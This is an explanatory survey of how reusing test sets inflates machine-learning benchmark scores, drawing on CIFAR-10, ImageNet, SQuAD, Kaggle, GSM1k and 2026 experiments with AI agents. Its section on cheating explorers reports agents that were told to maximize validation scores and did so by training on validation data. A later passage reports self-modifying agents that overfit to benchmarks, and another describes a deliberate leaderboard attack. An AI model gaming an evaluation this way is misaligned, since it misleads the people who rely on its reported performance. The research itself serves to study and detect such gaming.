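If selection has inflated published results, small studies should report higher accuracies than large ones. Varoquaux found this pattern when he combined several reviews of brain-imaging research, a field in which the median study had 89 samples. He cautioned that large studies often include more varied patients and scanners, which could make prediction harder. The autism contest gives some reason to think that this variety doesn't explain the whole pattern. Its data came from many hospitals, yet accuracy on the private set kept rising as Traut and colleagues trained the best models on more people. If more data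 improve models even when the patients are so varied, selection probably explains part of the higher accuracy in small studies.

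## Measured inflation in large benchmarks and competitions

Popular machine learning benchmarks have far more test items than most medical studies have patients, but researchers have also tested models on them far more often. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 photographs. Each paper may rest on many unpublished evaluations. If 15,000 models with a true accuracy of 95% were all chosen before any was scored, the best score would be less than one point too high on average. If each model depended on earlier scores, the worst-case error, √(k / n) for k models and n photographs, would exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing.

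Most attempts to determine which figure is more accurate date from 2019 and 2020, before the current generation of language models, and they found little inflation.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues repeated the original researchers' steps for building two famous test sets. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new photographs from the same large collection of tiny images as the original, and two team members took the role of the original student labelers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research on the old and new photographs.

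Every model did worse on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the models, from weakest to strongest on each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points | Drop on a normal scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
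| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the order of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against years of tuning as the cause of the drops in accuracy on the new sets, because the newest models should then have lost the most.

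Harder photographs alone can produce a slope above one, even if the newer classifiers have no additional strength. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each photograph has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. Applying it means converting each accuracy to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If all the new photographs are harder by the same amount, every classifier should fall by the same distance on this scale. In percentage points, that fall is much smaller for a classifier near 100% than for one at 85%.

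The last column of the table shows the falls after this conversion. On CIFAR-10 they are almost identical, so a uniform increase in difficulty explains the pattern, and inflation that grew over the years could account for little of it. On ImageNet, the scores of the two oldest methods fell slightly less than those of the newer ones, a difference equivalent to roughly one point of accuracy. This could be a small effect of adaptive overfitting, or the new photographs may vary more in difficulty.

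Recht and colleagues acknowledged that the pattern cannot rule out inflation of the same size in every model, which would lower all the new scores relative to the old ones without changing the slope. The experiment also could not have detected inflation of half a point, because scores on the new test sets have a margin of error of about one point.

### Why the new ImageNet photographs were harder

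The online workers saw grids of photographs and picked out those that showed a given object, such as a throne. Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who picked a photograph its selection frequency. They built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first than on the original test set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. The team had checked the labels in all three, so choosing different correctly labeled photographs was enough to change accuracy by about 14 points.

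The set with the 11.8-point drop was the one they had matched most closely to the original, whose average selection frequency they measured as 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had failed because each photograph's measured frequency, based on the judgments of about 10 workers, was partly luck.

They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin 10 times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These coins match the trick coins' record, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, most of the Flickr candidates had lower selection frequencies than the ImageNet photographs. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to have reached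 it by luck than an ImageNet photograph with the same measured frequency, and the matched photographs were harder than they seemed.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. The team estimated that if the true frequencies had matched, the gap in the models' scores would have been 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5, instead of 11.7. About 8 of the nearly 12 points therefore came from how Recht's group selected the photographs.

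The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. This is still consistent with inflation that isn't growing, but it is weaker evidence than a slope clearly above one. If the true slope were 0.92, the low end of that margin, about two points of the 26-point improvement from AlexNet to PNASNet would not have carried over to new photographs. The remaining 3.6-point gap could also include some adaptive overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the gap may also arise because the old photographs had passed two rounds of checking, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only the later round.

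Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, tested for overfitting without collecting new photographs. They shifted test images by a few pixels to make a classifier mislabel images it had got right. They then weighted the results to produce a second estimate of the error rate, which should match the ordinary one if the classifier did not depend on the test set. A large difference would reveal overfitting. The method correctly detected that the classifiers depended on their training data. It found no sign that either of the two designs they tried depended on the ImageNet test set, though it could have missed a small dependence.

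### Public and private scores in 120 competitions

Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison because their public and private scores normally come from random parts of a single test set. Any gap between a model's two scores is then due to overfitting or chance, not distribution shift. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, and studied the 34 scored by accuracy in most detail.

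They first plotted each submission's public score against its private score. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the two scores rose together and stayed close to equal. If contestants had mostly been fitting the public data, public scores would have kept rising after private scores stalled. The exception was a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, whose organizers confirmed a problem with the random split.

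Next they looked only at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, where overfitting should be worst. Of the four competitions with the most submissions (5,859 to 35,247), two showed hardly any gap between public and private scores, and two showed gaps of about one point. One of those two was a speech recognition contest where the private scores were higher, which is the opposite of overfitting. The public scores were higher in the other, a contest to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy.

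In their strictest analysis, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gaps. For each submission, they took the number of mistakes on the whole test set and calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If chance were the only cause, these p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In most of the four competitions, too many were close to 0. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions, then each team's first submission. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, since a team has learned nothing from the public scores when it makes its first submission.

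These p-values are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The insurance contest had 198,856 test examples, so the gap between public and private scores had a standard error of about a quarter of a point, and even a one-point gap was far outside the range of chance. Many contestants also use the same software and make the same mistakes, so one unlucky split can produce hundreds of small p-values. Some of the highest public scores will also be inflated by luck even if no contestant reacted to a score, and this inflation is not adaptive overfitting.

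Averaged over all submissions, the gap in most competitions was within two points either side of zero and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps:

- the robot contest with the faulty split
- one with a public test set of only 90 examples
- two with private test sets of 100 and 209 examples
- one with about 4,000 brain recordings that came from just seven people

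Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as examples of adaptive overfitting. That seems fair for the two small private sets, which make the comparison noisy but don't make the public set easier to overfit. It is more debatable for the public set of 90, because repeated choices should cause the most overfitting when the public test set is tiny.

Roelofs and colleagues used the accuracy competitions to suggest 10,000 test examples, public and private combined, as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but said a reliable recommendation would need broader research. The autism contest was well below that size. For the 86 competitions with other metrics, they had only overall scores and could not calculate margins of error, but the plots looked similar. They also questioned whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable.

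Kaggle contestants may be more careful than other researchers to avoid overfitting, because they know that the private scores decide the prizes. A researcher whose paper needs a high score on a public test set doesn't have that incentive.

### A new test for question answering

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rebuilt a language benchmark in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, because image classifiers might have been a special case. The benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its main metric, F1, measures how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of a correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team collected 7,938 new questions on 48 articles from the list that the original researchers had used, and tested more than 100 models from the public leaderboard on them.

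The old and new scores differed by an average of 1.5 points and formed a straight line when plotted against each other. If inflation had grown as scores rose, the line would have bent downward at the top. Miller and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of adaptive overfitting. However, the slope was 0.92, so a gain of 45 points on the old questions corresponded to a gain of about 41 on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting would lower the slope in this way.

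Among individual models, inflation doesn't clearly grow with the score. Miller's thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), reports a slope of 1.0 for a set of 25 models. The best of these, with an old score of 94.9, lost 2.3 points on the new questions. The third best lost 1.4, while a much weaker one, with an old score of 82.8, lost 2.2. If inflation did grow with the score, the effect was too small to distinguish from other differences between the models.

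SQuAD also has a development set whose answers are public. For years, researchers relied heavily on it to choose their models, which they then sent to the organizers for a score on the hidden test set. Scores on the two sets were still nearly equal. Miller's thesis describes one exception among the 25 models, which had an obvious gap because its developers had trained it directly on the development set.

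Distribution shift affected scores much more than rebuilding or reusing a test did. When Miller and colleagues wrote questions in the same way for other kinds of text, the models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers took the tests themselves and lost no more than 3 points on any of them.

### A controlled experiment with 36,000 models

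The rebuilt test sets show what happened after years of unrecorded choices, but in 2026 Fregonara and colleagues created the inflation on purpose. They used five benchmarks, two with images or simple signals and three with language tasks. On every benchmark, they trained eight model designs with 30 random combinations of settings each, then repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data, which made 7,200 models per benchmark. From each group of 30, they picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, then compared the two winners' test scores.

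The model chosen by test score can never do worse in this comparison, since it has the highest test score in the group. Its advantage was statistically clear after at most three combinations of settings on four of the benchmarks, and after about 15 on CIFAR-10. The size of the advantage is more informative, and it was often small compared with the differences caused by splitting the data differently. In many cases both methods picked the same model.

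A program drew all the combinations at random, so the experiment covers selection from a fixed list, not a person studying each result and designing the next model around it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines the question for AI agents that do machine learning research, and it still says that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests.

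### Fresh arithmetic problems for language models

A language model's drop on fresh questions is harder to interpret, because the old questions may have been in its training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) studied GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 similar problems without help from any language model, and called the new set GSM1k.

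The new problems were meant to be as difficult as the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they identified the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new problems were probably no harder.

Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. At 80% accuracy on 1,205 problems, the standard error is 1.2 points, so chance could explain a small gap for a single model, but 8 points is far more than chance would produce.

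To test for contamination, Zhang and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to generate the text of the old problems, since models usually assign a higher probability to text they have seen in training. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the old problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though the models gave the old problems a high probability and their developers had found a few of the problems in the training data.

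Zhang and colleagues therefore thought that contamination was not the whole explanation. They suggested that developers might have trained on material resembling the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Such a choice by developers can inflate a score even if the model was never trained on a test problem, but it is unlikely to account for eight points by itself. Picking the best of 100 equally good, independent versions on a test of this size would add about three points to a score of 80%. Saved versions of the same model are far from independent, so picking among them would add less.

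A model whose score doesn't drop on new problems may still have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubted that the company had kept the test problems out of the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones.

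Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models' accuracy changed when they answered paraphrased benchmark questions, but their ranking stayed largely the same. It concludes that benchmarks may overstate what models can do. Paraphrasing can expose a model that relies on familiar wording. It is less suited to measuring manual overfitting, because the underlying question and answer stay the same, and a model that people selected because it happened to do well on the original questions may also do well on the paraphrases.

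### Are model rankings still stable?

Hardt argues in his essay that benchmarks in the ImageNet era mainly offered a reliable ranking of models. Accuracy figures did not carry over from one data set to another, even between similar ones, but the order of the models usually did. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agreed with those on ImageNet. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

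Hardt gives two reasons to expect less stability with language models, and neither is manual overfitting. One is that language models differ in how much test-like material their training data included, whereas image classifiers had mostly been trained on the same dataset. His remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

The other reason is that many benchmarks combine scores from several tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads when they are the only two models. Now add two weak models that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay 2, 2 and 1. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt says that adding weak models has this effect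 on popular benchmarks.

Benchmarks with several tasks may also be easier to overfit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that a leaderboard with one overall score has one record to beat, while a model can be the best at several tasks in many different ways, depending on how users weight them. They prove that the test set size needed to track the best scores among k adaptively chosen models grows like log k if the number of tasks is fixed, but can grow like √k if the number of tasks grows in proportion to log k.

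They then attacked saved copies of four language model benchmarks with a version of Hardt's majority vote. Each submission sent each question to one of two strong models at random, and the final submission combined the most useful of these random choices. In one condition, the attacker saw a score only when a submission set a new overall record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's separate task scores whenever no earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The table shows the gap between the leaderboard's best score and its value on held-out questions in the worst tenth of trials, and how often the attacker came first on the reused questions but not the held-out ones.

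| Benchmark | Gap, overall records only | Gap, task scores | False winner, overall records only | False winner, task scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | at least 3.9 points | at least 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | at least 7.2 points | at least 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | at least 2.0 points | at least 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | at least 3.5 points | at least 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

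The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a person would make by hand. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has a similar effect. Their results are a reason not to assume that language model benchmarks with many scores are as stable as image benchmarks with a single score.

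## Explanations of why large test sets withstood reuse

A contestant who exploits the scores from a few thousand evaluations can gain more than 10 points on a test set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were probably used for more evaluations than that, yet their rankings of models stayed reliable. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be right. Each depends on a condition, such as similar models or a large number of labels, that doesn't hold everywhere.

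### Models that make the same mistakes

Picking the highest score exploits only the luck that differs between models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with 62% if they had made their mistakes independently.

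If two models each have accuracy p and their mistakes have correlation ρ, exactly one will be right on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the items. The models' average accuracy was 75.6%, so a share of 15% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. Picking the best of many equally good models with that correlation inflates apparent accuracy √(1 − 0.59), or 64%, as much as picking from independent ones.

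On CIFAR-10, Mania and colleagues found 97.5% agreement among 20 models from an automated search for network designs. This is higher than on ImageNet largely because the models were right 96.8% of the time. At that accuracy, even independent models would have agreed on 93.8% of the photographs. The correlation between the models is about 0.60, almost the same as on ImageNet.

They also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the true accuracy. The union bound allows 257,397 models, provided nobody chooses them using the scores. Mania and colleagues raised this number about fourfold by comparing each model with a similar one. If the first model's score is accurate, the second's can be far off only because of the photographs on which the two models differ, and there are relatively few of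 those. The gain in precision is small, since the union bound alone gives a margin of about 1.04 points for a million models.

The number rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy photographs right and that mistakes on the rest are independent. To match the measured agreement, about 65% of the photographs would have to be easy. In fact, all 66 models were right on only 27.8%, and all were wrong on 4.7%. Mania and colleagues argued that the real pattern probably allows even more models, because the models' mistakes on hard photographs are not independent.

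Similarity between models helps less when researchers choose each model after seeing earlier scores. The guarantee must then cover the whole tree of models they might have reached, including those nobody trained. Mania and colleagues proved that the limit on the error falls if a small enough set of representatives closely resembles every model in the tree. In one version of their result, the limit for 400 tests on 50,000 photographs would fall from 59 points to 13, but only if every model agreed with a representative on more than 99.7% of the photographs, far above the measured 85%.

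This explanation does not apply when people try models that make different mistakes. Hardt's random lists, for example, agree with one another on only half the questions. Mania and colleagues did not know why image classifiers are so similar, or whether other kinds of model are too.

### Many possible labels

A random list of answers is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, but only about 1/m of the time when there are m equally likely labels. For large m, the standard error of its score is about 1/√(mn), where n is the number of test items. On 50,000 items, this is 0.014 percentage points with 1,000 labels, compared with 0.22 points with two. A contestant who submits random lists can therefore gain much less from chance when there are many labels.

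Feldman and colleagues proved an upper limit on the inflation that k looks at a test set can produce if the contestant starts with no knowledge of its labels. For n test examples and m possible labels, the limit is the larger of √(k / (mn)) and k / n, ignoring constants and logarithms. While the first term is larger, 10 times as many possible labels require 10 times as many looks for the same inflation. Their practical attack needed 100 times as many looks, so it was unclear which figure was right.

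Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, answered this with an attack that nearly reaches the limit. With a single look, the contestant gives label 1 to every item. If the score is at least 1/m, she keeps those answers, and otherwise she gives label 2 to every item. This works because some labels are slightly more common in the test set by chance. With more looks, she divides the items into groups and does the same in each, so 10 times as many labels do require only 10 times as many looks.

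For ImageNet, the second term, k / n, becomes the larger one after only about 50 looks (50,000 items divided by 1,000 labels). After that, having many labels helps less. At 5,000 looks, the limit is about 10 points with 1,000 labels and 22 with two, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Real contestants also know a lot about the labels, since a good model rules out most of them. The three-point gain by Feldman and colleagues came from considering only a model's top two predictions. Without that restriction, they gained 1.44 points by concentrating on the 10,000 photographs where the model was least confident, and only 0.42 points by using its predictions as background information. The protection therefore depends on how many labels remain plausible. It disappears for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and it is unlikely to be the main reason for the good results on CIFAR-10, which has only 10 labels.

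### Researchers who forget

The factor of 22 in Zrnic and Hardt's formula, √(22 × log k / n), depends on how quickly a researcher forgets. If two researchers with different histories start seeing the same results, and old results keep 90% of their influence each round, the difference between the researchers' states shrinks by 10% per round. If a state has limited precision, as when people remember only the first few digits of a score, the two states eventually become identical, and both researchers choose the same next model. Older results then no longer affect the choice, so the tree of possible models has to branch only over recent rounds.

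The number of rounds that matter is roughly ln(1 / (1 − λ)) / ln(1 / λ), where λ is the share of influence that remains after each round. This gives 22 rounds when λ is 90% but 458 when it is 99%, so the explanation is weak for someone who forgets slowly.

Zrnic and Hardt also proved that letting a researcher see only her last few models and scores doesn't reduce the worst-case error, since she can encode earlier results in each new model. The guarantee also fails if her memory has unlimited precision, because she can later amplify a tiny trace of an old result. They did not test whether real researchers forget in the way the theory requires.

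### Strategies that fit in a few words

Another explanation ignores the number of looks and asks how much information it takes to describe the model that researchers end up with. There are at most 2^b descriptions that are b bits long. Substituting k = 2^b into the best-of-k formula gives

average inflation ≤ standard error × √(2b × ln 2)

If a researcher's final recipe is one of 1,024 that she could have listed beforehand, the limit on her score's inflation is the same as for picking the best of 1,024 models, even if she looks at the test set 100,000 times. A short recipe can't record many chance patterns in the test set. Recording the answers to 400 unrelated yes-or-no questions takes 400 bits. The leaf researcher's recipe takes three bits, one each for whether to crop the photographs, use the larger network and add rotated copies.

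The language of the descriptions must not depend on the test set. Suppose researchers try hundreds of techniques on a test set, keep the one that scores best and give it a name. The name is short, but it encodes the result of the whole search. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, avoid this by imagining an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created. He knows everything that was known then but nothing discovered since. The description length is the fewest bits he would need to reproduce the result.

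A description can leave out the network's millions of parameters because the referee retrains the network from new random starting values. For an ImageNet model, it can include the instruction "Train with momentum 0.9" because momentum, a way of speeding up training, is older than the test set. Batch normalization, a later technique for rescaling the numbers inside a network, may have become popular because it improved scores on this test set, so the description can't simply name it. Arora and Zhang had to spell out the equation, which added about 100 bits.

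They counted English text at one bit per character, or at 10 bits per word if it used a simplified vocabulary like the one in aircraft maintenance manuals. Describing ResNet-152, a leading image classifier from 2015, took between 426 and 1,032 bits. The lower figure applies if the referee already knows AlexNet, which its developers described in a paper before the 2012 ImageNet contest began.

On the 50,000 photographs, ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.49%, counting an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. With 95% probability, its true error rate is at most 7.39% for the shortest description and 9.49% for the longest. The inflation is therefore at most about three to five points, depending on the description, which is far below the worst-case limit of over 100%. The 9.49% limit still allows a true error rate twice the reported one. Arora and Zhang also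 wrote the referee's vocabulary long after 2012, when they knew which older techniques had succeeded, so their choice of words may have carried some information that the description's length does not count.

Arora and Zhang criticized the other explanations. They doubted that anyone could test whether researchers forget. But their description of ResNet-152 is some evidence against forgetting, because its developers reused AlexNet's methods for altering training photographs and for testing. Arora and Zhang also thought the assumption of independent mistakes on hard photographs was difficult to verify. This objection applies to the figure of 100 million models, but not to the measured similarity. Finally, they noted that the theory about many labels uses an unnatural distribution of data.

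### Recipes passed between AI agents

In June 2026, Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth and Steven Wu published *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a direct test of this explanation. They used AI agents because an agent can start again with no memory of earlier results. All the agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus.

The experiment had three stages:

1. An "explorer" trained models for up to several hundred rounds. It saw each model's validation score but not the validation examples.
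2. A "compressor" read the explorer's records and described its strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other agents checked the description for gaps.
3. A "reproducer" received only this description, some starter code and the training data. It wrote its own code and trained a model, without seeing any validation scores.

The researchers repeated the last two stages for each checkpoint, a point where the explorer reached a new best validation score. A reproduction succeeded if the explorer's score was at most 5% better than the reproducer's, in relative terms.

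| Task | Validation examples | Successes with 32 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Artificial gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Predicting text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
| Generating images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

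The total was 38 of 41 with 32 tokens and stayed the same with 64. One text prediction strategy involved about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. It kept its performance when described in 16 tokens but got much worse at eight, when the description left out the batch size and some other settings. The explorers' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout that they never saw, so there was little overfitting.

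The 5% tolerance is loose. If an explorer reaches 94% accuracy, a reproducer needs only 89.5% to succeed. On the film reviews, agents given a blank description averaged 91.1%, while an explorer in a related experiment finished at 94.3%, so a blank description would probably have passed the test. The census data have the same problem, with 79.2% for a blank description and 81.9% for an explorer.

Some of the tokens also convey more than the imaginary referee would allow. One CIFAR-10 description asks for a network "with BatchNorm", meaning batch normalization, which Arora and Zhang needed 100 bits to explain. The validation photographs came from CIFAR-10's public test set, on which researchers had been comparing such techniques for years. A language model trained on their papers could have learned what works on those photographs before the experiment started. Bertran, Roth and Wu discuss the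 related danger that the model had memorized some of the validation data, and say their results don't fully rule it out.

The artificial gene data avoids both problems because the researchers generated it themselves. The reproducers succeeded at all four checkpoints. With a blank description, agents averaged 61.8% accuracy, below the 74.9% that an explorer reached in the related experiment, so the short description must have accounted for most of the improvement here.

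The formal guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry about 530 bits, which is within the range that Arora and Zhang found for ResNet-152. For 5,000 validation examples, the guarantee is only that the reproducer's score is within about 20 points of its true accuracy, and it doesn't cover the explorer's own model. Bertran, Roth and Wu treat the number of tokens as a rough measure of complexity, because the compressor uses a technical shorthand with far fewer likely combinations.

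### One bit of feedback

In the related experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far, not its score. This idea comes from the Ladder, an algorithm for competition leaderboards. Bertran, Roth and Wu ran this version and the ordinary one three times on each of eight data sets. On the unseen holdout, the explorers with one bit of feedback matched or slightly outperformed those with full scores on all eight. The useful differences between strategies were apparently large enough to notice without exact scores.

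This version gives a stronger guarantee, and it covers the explorer's own model. The researchers allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the seventh can come after any of about 14 million sequences of answers (the number of ways to place six improvements among the other 49 submissions), or about 24 bits. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. A more exact calculation for the five classification tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual differences between the validation and holdout scores were 0 to 1.9 points.

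Some researchers have suggested that people behave much like these explorers, reacting mainly to clear improvements on the best result. Allouah and Duchi show why this protects less when a benchmark has several scores. Suppose three models have the following error rates on two tasks:

| Model | First task | Second task | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
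| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If a developer submits them in this order, B sets a new record on the average. C does not, but it sets one on the second task. The developer learns something about the test set from every record. Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of clear records can grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

### When the explorers cheated

If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, an overfitted result should fail to reproduce. To test this, Bertran, Roth and Wu gave the explorers the validation examples themselves and told them their sole objective was to maximize validation performance. They also used smaller validation sets for five of the eight tasks, with only 200 photographs for CIFAR-10, and put wrong labels on some of the data in two tasks. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the explorer's validation result was more than 10% better than its holdout result.

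None of these 38 results reproduced, even with descriptions of up to 128 tokens. Six of the other 64 also failed to reproduce, so the test caught every badly overfitted model and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest.

However, the explorers had overfitted mostly by training on the validation examples. This is contamination, which a reproducer without those examples could not have repeated however long the description was. The experiment shows that failure to reproduce can reveal gross cheating. It is weaker evidence that such a failure can reveal manual overfitting, which would often inflate a score by only a point or two, too little for the 5% test to detect.

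### From resettable agents to people

Researchers can't be made to forget what they know and work only from a 32-token note. The closest equivalent is for a second laboratory to rebuild a method from a published paper, but papers are much longer, and the second laboratory has usually seen the same benchmark results as the first. The best evidence that models designed by people have short descriptions is still Arora and Zhang's count of the description length for ResNet-152 and one similar network. Both were successful published designs, so the count may not apply to less successful or more complicated ones.

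The explorers also worked under unusually good conditions. In the main experiment, they had a fixed metric, a fixed validation set and the neutral instruction "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." A person who wants a publishable result may remove blurred photographs from the validation set or switch to a metric that gives her model a higher score. A description of her model would not include those decisions. If a reproducer's model were then scored on the same reduced set, its score could have some of the same inflation and appear to confirm her result.

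Agents sometimes overfit too. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examines agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that do well on a benchmark. Several common rules for accepting changes overfitted to the benchmark, and one wrongly accepted 71 changes even with 10,000 test items. Picking the best of several candidates produced large gaps between measured and true performance, but its final true improvement was as large as that of the paper's own method, which had almost no gap.

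### When data are few

The limit that short descriptions place on overfitting depends heavily on the size of the test set. The table shows the most that selection could inflate a score, on average, for models with a true accuracy of 75%.

| Length of description | 100 test items | 10,000 test items | 50,000 test items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 bits | 16 points | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 bits | no useful limit | 5.1 points | 2.3 points |
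| 500 bits | no useful limit | 11.4 points | 5.1 points |

Ten yes-or-no decisions about how to prepare the data and train the model take only 10 bits to record. They can inflate a score only slightly on a test set of 50,000 photographs, but by up to 16 points on average on a test set of 100 patients. A medical researcher can therefore use a simple, easily reproducible recipe and still report a badly inflated score.

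The other theoretical protections are also weak here. Many medical questions have only two possible answers, so they don't benefit from having many labels. Even if a researcher's old results lose 10% of their influence each round, Zrnic and Hardt's formula gives an error of about 70 points, ignoring constants, for 10 looks at 100 patients.

Similarity between models reduces inflation by the same proportion whatever the size of the test set, but inflation is much larger to begin with on small test sets. For the best of 10 equally good models tested on 100 patients, mistakes as strongly correlated as those of the ImageNet models would reduce the average inflation only from 6.7 points to 4.3.

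## Keeping test data unseen until the end

A researcher with 100 patients can get an unbiased score if she sets some of their data aside and doesn't look at it until she has chosen her model. This is the oldest remedy for manual overfitting. It works regardless of how many models she tries, how similar they are, or how she picks among them. But it leaves her less data for building and choosing the model, and it requires her to stop choosing once she has seen the final score.

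### Three sets in practice

The leaf researcher could have moved 400 of her 2,000 training photographs into a validation set. She would then have trained each version on the remaining 1,600, compared the versions by validation score, and used the 400 test photographs only once, after choosing a version. The chosen version's validation score would still be about two points too high on average, but its test score would be unbiased. The smaller training set might make every version slightly worse.

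Many papers use 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The University of Edinburgh notes find no real justification for fixed percentages. They suggest training on as much data as possible while leaving enough validation and test data to keep the error bars acceptable. A researcher could also retrain the chosen model on the training and validation sets combined. The notes' author would try this to win a competition but usually avoids it in research, because retraining makes comparisons with other papers less controlled. A retrained neural network is also sometimes worse, and there is no validation data left to check it with.

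The notes recommend publishing test scores only for the final model and a few reference models, but publishing validation scores for more of the intermediate versions. If a paper gives only a test score, other researchers can compare their unfinished models only with that score, so they will be tempted to check their own test scores early and often.

People who know the rule can still break it. Greg Park, a Kaggle competitor, understood cross-validation and the dangers of overfitting but gradually slipped into fitting the public test data. He reached second place on the public leaderboard, then fell below one of the available baselines in the final ranking. A researcher disappointed by her single test score can report it anyway, or improve the model and collect new test data.

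### Test labels that the researcher can't see

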